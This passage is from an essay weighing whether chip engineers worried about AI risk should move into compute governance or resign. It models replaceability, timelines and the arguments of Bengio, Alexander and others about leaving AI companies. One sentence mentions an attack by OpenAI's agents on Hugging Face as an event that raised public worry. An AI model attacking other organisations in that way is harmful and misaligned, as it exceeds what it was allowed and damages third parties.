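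Hardware experts would be more useful if auditors also had to check how companies use their computing power, as Larsen and Dean propose. An auditor would then have to judge whether a company's chip records were complete and whether its figures for the computing power used for research and for serving customers were plausible. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2023 that jobs at outside auditing organisations were a speculative possibility. The accord makes these jobs more likely but doesn't create them yet.

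### Whether there is time to train

Todd plans for three scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within one to four years, and AI then makes perhaps five years of progress in a year or less. In the second, automation comes in the early 2030s, but software alone can't keep speeding up progress. Further acceleration requires building many more chips and takes three to ten years. In the third, AI progress stalls until someone finds a new approach or the economy can pay for much more computing power.

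The first scenario leaves a person little time to train. According to Qureshi, Jack Clark of Anthropic has given a 60% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028. Hardware skills would probably matter most in the second scenario, because chip supply would then determine the pace of AI.

In his May 2026 book, Todd compares jobs by their impact, the career capital they build, how well they fit the person, how satisfying they are and what they teach about other options. He gives career capital less weight when time is short, but doesn't ignore it. He advises people to plan for the next five to ten years, and says a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the time spent in about four or five years.

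That is slightly optimistic for someone who does nothing else useful during the year of training. At 20% more output a year, it takes five years of work after the training to make up for the lost one, or six years in total. In general, training breaks even when

gain in productivity = years of training ÷ (years available − years of training)

| Length of training | 3 years available | 5 years available | 10 years available |
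|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 2 years | 200% | 67% | 25% |
| 4 years | impossible | 400% | 67% |

An experienced chip engineer who spends a year learning about policy can easily pass these thresholds, because their earlier work designing faster chips probably did nothing to lower risk. A four-year degree is much riskier. It makes sense over ten years, but over five it is worthwhile only if the graduate becomes at least five times as productive. That is possible for someone who could contribute almost nothing without the degree, but such a person might find other useful work sooner. Qureshi reports that people can move into operations, communications or policy jobs related to AI risk within months.

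The formula treats every year as equally important. Todd expects people to have the most impact in the years just before and after AI reaches human level, which makes it more worthwhile to train in time for those years. The formula also leaves out harm done during training. An engineer who spends two years making Nvidia's chips faster may learn a lot, but also brings powerful AI a little closer.

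For people who want to build security into new chips, training is only part of the delay. Someone who trains for two years from January 2027 could start work on a new feature in early 2029. By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, chips with that feature would replace older ones in frontier AI between late 2032 and late 2036. If AI research is automated by 2028, checks that run on existing chips and rules for using those chips will matter far more than new chip features.

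Not everyone needs to plan for the fastest scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that people should consider both how likely each scenario is and how much they could achieve in it. A first-year student who can't contribute to hardware policy before 2030 would have little effect on a transformation in 2028, so they might reasonably prepare for a later one, even if 2028 is the most likely date. An engineer with ten years at a chip company could help with export rules or location checks next year, so they have much less reason to wait.

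## How much difference one person makes

An engineer choosing between a job at Nvidia and one in policy needs to know how much difference each would make. So many people work on AI chips that one more usually makes almost no difference. However, a few engineers may make powerful AI arrive more than a day sooner, and a specialist in a very small field can matter more than an average engineer in a large one.

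### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

The counterfactual impact of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an engineer designs a circuit that makes a chip 1% faster. If a colleague would have designed the same circuit a month later, the engineer's counterfactual impact is only that the world gets the circuit a month earlier.

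Replaceability is the share of a person's contribution that someone else would have made if the person had declined the job. If the company would certainly have hired someone 80% as productive, replaceability is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the company had an 80% chance of finding an equally good engineer and would otherwise have left the post empty.

An engineer can be harder for the whole industry to replace than for one company, and AI progress depends on the whole industry. If Nvidia fills the post with an engineer from AMD, AMD is a person short. The industry makes up the loss only when someone joins from outside, for example from a company that makes chips for cars.

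### What an average engineer changes

A simple model multiplies the time an engineer works by the factors that dilute their effect:

time brought forward = time worked × (elasticity ÷ number of engineers) × company's share of supply × (1 − replaceability) × share of compute growth from better chips

Elasticity here is the percentage increase in a company's rate of chip improvement if it has 1% more engineers. It is probably below 1, because engineers duplicate some of each other's work and share the same test equipment. The table shows a worked example of the model with illustrative figures.

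| Step | Factor | Time brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| One year's work, elasticity 0.5, 30,000 engineers | 365 days × 0.5 ÷ 30,000 | 8.8 minutes |
| The company supplies 60% of the world's AI compute | × 0.6 | 5.3 minutes |
| Replaceability is 0.8 | × 0.2 | 63 seconds |
| Better chips cause 40% of the growth in compute | × 0.4 | 25 seconds |

After a year of this engineer's work, the world has as much computing power as it would otherwise have had 25 seconds later.

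Two of these figures have some evidence behind them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supplied a little over 66% of AI computing capacity by late 2025. Using that share would raise the result to 28 seconds. The 40% is the average share of compute growth that came from better chips in recent years. The figures for elasticity and replaceability are guesses.

The staff figure is a round number, and it is hard to say whom it should include, since people at TSMC and the memory makers also improve Nvidia's chips. But only a very large error would change the conclusion. The result is 50 seconds with 15,000 engineers and 13 seconds with 60,000.

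AI progress also depends on algorithms and data, so the engineer's work brings AI forward by less time than it brings computing power forward. If better chips have contributed between a tenth and a third of recent AI progress, the engineer brings AI forward by 6 to 21 seconds. The other factors in the estimate are so uncertain that this correction matters little, so the comparisons below use the simpler figure of 25 seconds.

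### An engineer who removes a bottleneck

Now suppose that a single fault is holding up the same company's next chip, and an engineer fixes it a week before anyone else would have. Everyone else's work on that chip then reaches customers a week earlier. The week already allows for what others would have done, so replaceability is zero:

7 days × 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 days

This is almost 6,000 times the average engineer's effect. Replaceability explains a factor of five. The remaining factor of about 1,150 arises because this engineer moves the whole company forward by a week, while an average engineer moves it forward by less than nine minutes a year.

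No reasonable change to the other assumptions closes this gap. Even with an elasticity of 1, half as many engineers and no replaceability, a year of work by an average engineer brings computing power forward by only 8.4 minutes.

The 1.7-day estimate is probably too high for most cases. By the bottleneck rule, finishing a design early adds little if the company then has to wait for memory. The calculation also assumes that every later generation of chips arrives a week earlier. Chip companies work on several generations at once, so the next chip may keep its original date, and the lead would disappear when that chip ships.

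Few engineers ever get such an opportunity. If ten of the 30,000 get one each year, a new employee with average odds has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being among them. That adds 48 seconds to the expected effect of the job, about twice as much as a year of ordinary work. The odds are better for a senior architect and worse for a recent graduate who tests finished circuits.

### Whether 25 seconds matters

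A tiny delay can still matter if the stakes are large enough. If bringing AI forward by a year adds two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, bringing it forward by a day adds about 0.0055 points, and bringing it forward by 25 seconds adds about 0.0000016 points, or 16 in a billion.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, 16 billionths is equivalent to about 130 expected deaths. The engineer's year of work will almost certainly not affect whether a catastrophe happens, but there is a minute chance that it will make an enormous difference.

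The same reasoning can favour faster chips, because about 48 people die every 25 seconds and advanced AI might save them if it arrived that much sooner. If speeding up AI by a year adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk, the engineer's 25 seconds add 13 expected deaths. The model estimates how much one person changes the date of powerful AI, but not whether an earlier date is bad.

### Chip work compared with governance work

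Going by 80,000 Hours' 2023 count, only a few dozen people work on compute governance in order to reduce catastrophic risk. Each of them provides a much larger share of the total effort than a chip engineer does, but the effort may fail. A similar model gives the effect of one specialist:

reduction in risk = chance that the policy works × reduction if it works × (elasticity ÷ years of work by the whole field) × (1 − replaceability)

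Suppose 40 people work for five years on a policy that would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, for example by making it possible to verify an agreement between states. That is 200 person-years of work. Suppose also that 1% more work raises the chance of success by 0.5% of its current value, and that replaceability is 0.5, because few hardware experts want these jobs. These figures are again illustrative.

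| One year's work | Assumption | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Governance specialist | The policy has a 10% chance of working | −1,250 billionths |
| Governance specialist | 1% chance | −125 billionths |
| Governance specialist | 0.1% chance | −12.5 billionths |
| Average chip engineer | A year's acceleration adds 2 percentage points of risk | +16 billionths |
| Average chip engineer | It adds 0.2 points | +1.6 billionths |
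| Engineer who removes a bottleneck | It adds 2 points | +92,000 billionths |
| Engineer who removes a bottleneck | It adds 0.2 points | +9,200 billionths |

Even if acceleration is very harmful, the specialist does more good than the average engineer does harm, as long as the policy has more than about a 1 in 800 chance of working. Above that threshold, an average engineer who moves into governance helps mainly through the new job. Leaving the old job accounts for about 1% of the benefit if the policy has a 10% chance of working, and for more than half if the chance is 0.1%.

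The result is reversed for an engineer who would otherwise remove a bottleneck. Stopping matters much more than what the engineer does next, because leaving avoids 92,000 billionths of risk, while a year of average governance work removes at most 1,250 billionths. Such an engineer may also be exceptional at governance work. Someone who had noticed in time that the American rules ignored the H20's fast memory could have done far more than an average specialist.

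One person's mistakes also matter more in a small field. If the policy has a 6% chance of lowering the risk by a percentage point and a 4% chance of raising it by as much, for instance by worsening relations between the United States and China, the specialist's expected benefit falls to 250 billionths. If the policy is more likely to do harm than good, a well-meaning specialist is more dangerous than an average chip engineer. The comparison favours governance only for people who have good reason to think their policy would help.

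### Whether an early push grows over time

Critics of work that speeds up AI argue that speeding it up slightly now can have a large effect later. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 online essay, argues that progress often looks exponential at first, so moving the curve up slightly can bring a catastrophe much closer. In the comments, a defender of the essay gives the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which would grow to about $12 billion after ten years at 20% a year.

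A commenter objected that compounding makes no difference on an exponential curve. The contribution can be measured by how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. Suppose the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and someone raises it by 1% today. The world would otherwise have made that gain in about four days (ln 1.01 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.011 years). The extra computing power grows at the same rate as the total, so the lead stays at four days.

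The commenter's rule holds even if growth speeds up, as it might once AI does most chip research, as long as the pace depends only on the level already reached. A field that reaches tomorrow's level today follows the same path as before, one day ahead, so the models above don't need an extra term for compounding. The commenter also noticed that the "small" push in the essay's graph equaled a third to a half of the time left before the catastrophe, which hardly any individual could achieve.

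The rule fails if the push also changes the pace of later progress. For example, an extra $2 billion from investors who would otherwise have stayed out of AI moves the field forward by a fixed time and also pays for faster progress afterwards.

### Investment and know-how

Better chips can attract investment. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), who opposes a pause, writes in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment in the short run and on Moore's law in the long run. wolajacy also thinks that investors are easily frightened and that lost momentum would be hard to restore. If so, chip engineers help keep investors interested as well as improving the chips. For example, if every 1% of extra price-performance led companies to spend 0.5% more, the average engineer's effect would rise by half, to 38 seconds.

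Chip engineers would also matter more if investment stopped growing, because better chips would then cause all the growth in the computing power added each year. The last factor in the model would rise from 40% to 100%, and the result would rise from 25 seconds to 63.

Know-how spreads too. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a forum post on AI safety and acceleration, warn that a group that builds better hardware might speed up Nvidia just by showing that the improvement is possible. Rivals can also learn from Nvidia. If they all copied an engineer's improvement immediately, it would affect the whole supply of chips instead of 60%, and the 25 seconds would become 42. Adding the extra investment brings it to about a minute.

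These corrections are large relative to the original figure, but far too small to imply that an average engineer brings AI forward by days.

### "Others would do it anyway"

People who work on AI despite worrying about it often say someone else would soon do the same work. The 2023 essay quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who made this point about RLHF, a method of training models with people's judgments of their answers. Christiano thought safety research causes only a small part of AI progress, and that others would have had more and more reason to develop RLHF themselves.

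*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that this assumes an efficient market. Few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure, so even if an idea seemed obvious to one of them, years might have passed before another tried it. This is a good reply for a neglected research method, but it is weaker for chips in 2026. The largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year and several of them design their own chips, so an obvious improvement is unlikely to go untried for long. It is reasonable to assume that most chip engineers are highly replaceable, though not the few whose skills are rare.

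The essay's other reply is that many small accelerations add up. Suppose 3,000 of the 30,000 engineers in the example would rather not speed up AI, but each stays because 25 seconds seems trivial. Together their 25 seconds come to 0.9 days a year. If they all left, the effect could be much larger, because a replaceability of 0.8 applies to one person who leaves while the others stay. A company that loses a tenth of its engineers at once may not find replacements. If it found none, its chips would improve about 5% more slowly, and the world's computing power would fall 4.5 days further behind each year.

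Adding up the engineers' contributions shows that 3,000 people can each correctly conclude that they hardly matter, even though together they matter quite a lot. The total does not make any single engineer's contribution larger than the model implies. Engineers also have a reason to act as a group, because the company can replace the first few who leave much more easily than the last few.

The essay compares speeding up AI with stealing. Most people accept that theft can be necessary in rare cases, but they demand strong evidence that a particular theft was. The essay proposes the same standard for work that advances AI, because money and prestige encourage people to find excuses for it. A commenter who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind replied that safety researchers face social pressure in the opposite direction. Chip engineers seem closer to the essay's description, because their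 employers pay them well to make faster chips.

### What a resignation can do

The model counts only the work lost when someone leaves a job. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 had a much larger effect. Coxon, an AI researcher, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the subject surged. Company chiefs then added to that attention by calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Anthropic could hire someone else to do Coxon's research, but the replacement would not have produced the public reaction.

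Most people who resign should expect to have far less effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, says that earlier warnings spread only among people who already followed the subject, and then faded. Coxon's warning spread further because the public had become more worried during the year, after events such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Lambert thinks Coxon had no idea what would follow.

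Coxon also had help from people who had not resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. If those staff had all left years earlier, they could not have supported the warning as current employees.

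A chip engineer's resignation would probably attract less notice, because chip engineers cannot report on how unreleased AI models behave without seeing them, and they do not see them. An engineer who had seen a company ignore smuggling might be an exception. Resigning can also influence colleagues. If one departure persuades ten other engineers to leave, its effect on chip progress is eleven times as large, but by the earlier figures that is still under five minutes for a year's work.

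### The case against leaving

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay critical of the AI safety community, argues that individual withdrawal, in which worried people avoid AI work one by one, does more harm than good. Government rules also bind people who aren't worried about AI, while voluntary agreements between companies affect only companies that are. If worried people leave, AI progress will slow slightly, but AI companies will hire fewer safety researchers, and those who remain in the field will have less access to leading models and less influence over the people who build them. Governments will also hear from AI experts who see no danger.

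The essay's argument about credibility applies to chips, because officials will get poor advice if everyone who has designed chips thinks AI is harmless. Its argument about lost safety research applies much less, because few people join chip companies to do that research. An engineer can also gain credibility and then leave.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of the safety researchers he knows feel they may take part in enormous harm by continuing their work, but that less conscientious people will take their places if they stop. Benton left for METR because he thinks governments will not restrain AI companies while outsiders cannot see what happens inside them.

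Whether a replacement is conscientious matters greatly in some jobs and hardly at all in others. A matrix unit is equally fast whether or not its designer worries about AI. But someone who checks suspicious orders, or decides how hard Nvidia's location software should be to fool, can do the job well or badly in ways that affect risk. Fear of a worse replacement is therefore a good reason to stay in security or export compliance, but not in a job that only makes chips faster.

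A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* recommends deciding case by case. Someone who joins a company to promote safety should later check what they actually work on, whether they have argued for the changes they came to make, and whether their own views are changing under colleagues' influence in ways they would not have wanted. This seems better than a general rule because jobs at the same company differ so much in their effects.

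### Whether to stop when others will not

In the autumn of 2026 the argument widened to companies and countries. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to mean the view that people and companies worried about AI are morally obliged to stop, regardless of what their competitors do. Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the leading companies that take safety seriously to pause together just before AI becomes superintelligent, for as long as they are ahead of everyone else, and use the time for safety research.

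This fallback plan only works if the careful companies have a long lead and good safety teams, and they might have neither if every worried employee quit. But the argument hardly supports working at Nvidia, because faster chips that all developers can buy don't lengthen anyone's lead. An engineer convinced by Alexander would do better to join the chip team of a developer they trust, or to work on export controls if the companies they fear are Chinese.

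In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a worldwide pause may fail, which may leave the world dependent on the fallback. But he thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that moderate calls to stop probably help both the pause and the fallback. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving says a company could pause on the condition that it will resume if others don't follow, and move its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. A chip company could similarly move engineers from faster arithmetic to security features.

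In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the reasoning behind the fallback, arguing that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. A company that races because it trusts itself more than its rivals fails this test, because its rivals can reason the same way and then they all race. According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander has replied that he too wants an agreement first, and after that a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

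Vitalik's test counts against the replaceability argument, because if every chip engineer reasons that someone else would do the work, the work always gets done, including by people who wish nobody did it. But the test does not predict what will happen if only one engineer leaves. The model is a better guide to that, and it predicts that for most engineers, leaving will change very little.

### Bengio's call to leave AI companies

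Yoshua Bengio's open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), called on AI researchers to quit. Bengio is one of the founders of modern deep learning and led the work on the *International AI Safety Report*. He writes that he long dismissed colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe in his work, and that he told himself others would solve any serious problems in time.

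Bengio does not condemn people who stay, and he grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work does too little to slow the race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that the United States must develop self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that it must do so before the others.

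Researchers who agree with Bengio have a practical alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio writes that such groups lack "time, and people like you". He is recruiting for his own organisation, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully.

Bengio addressed researchers at AI companies, and his argument applies only partly to chip companies. Nvidia's engineers build hardware for the race he wants to slow, and they can just as easily tell themselves that someone else will deal with the consequences. But they have less reason to stay than the researchers, since a job at Nvidia doesn't let them see the most advanced models and gives them little chance to make those models safer.

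On the other hand, most of them would achieve less by leaving than AI researchers would. Probably far fewer than 30,000 researchers develop a leading model, so each contributes a larger share of the result and is harder to replace. LawZero needs people who know how to train AI models, so a chip designer would have to look elsewhere. Think tanks and government offices that work on compute governance are one option, but they have fewer jobs.

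Bengio's call therefore applies most strongly to senior chip engineers who could bring a new generation of chips forward by weeks. An average engineer who leaves Nvidia to design chips for washing machines delays AI by about 25 seconds for each year they would have worked at Nvidia. The same engineer might do much more good by finding out whether smugglers can fool a location check, if the government will act on the answer.
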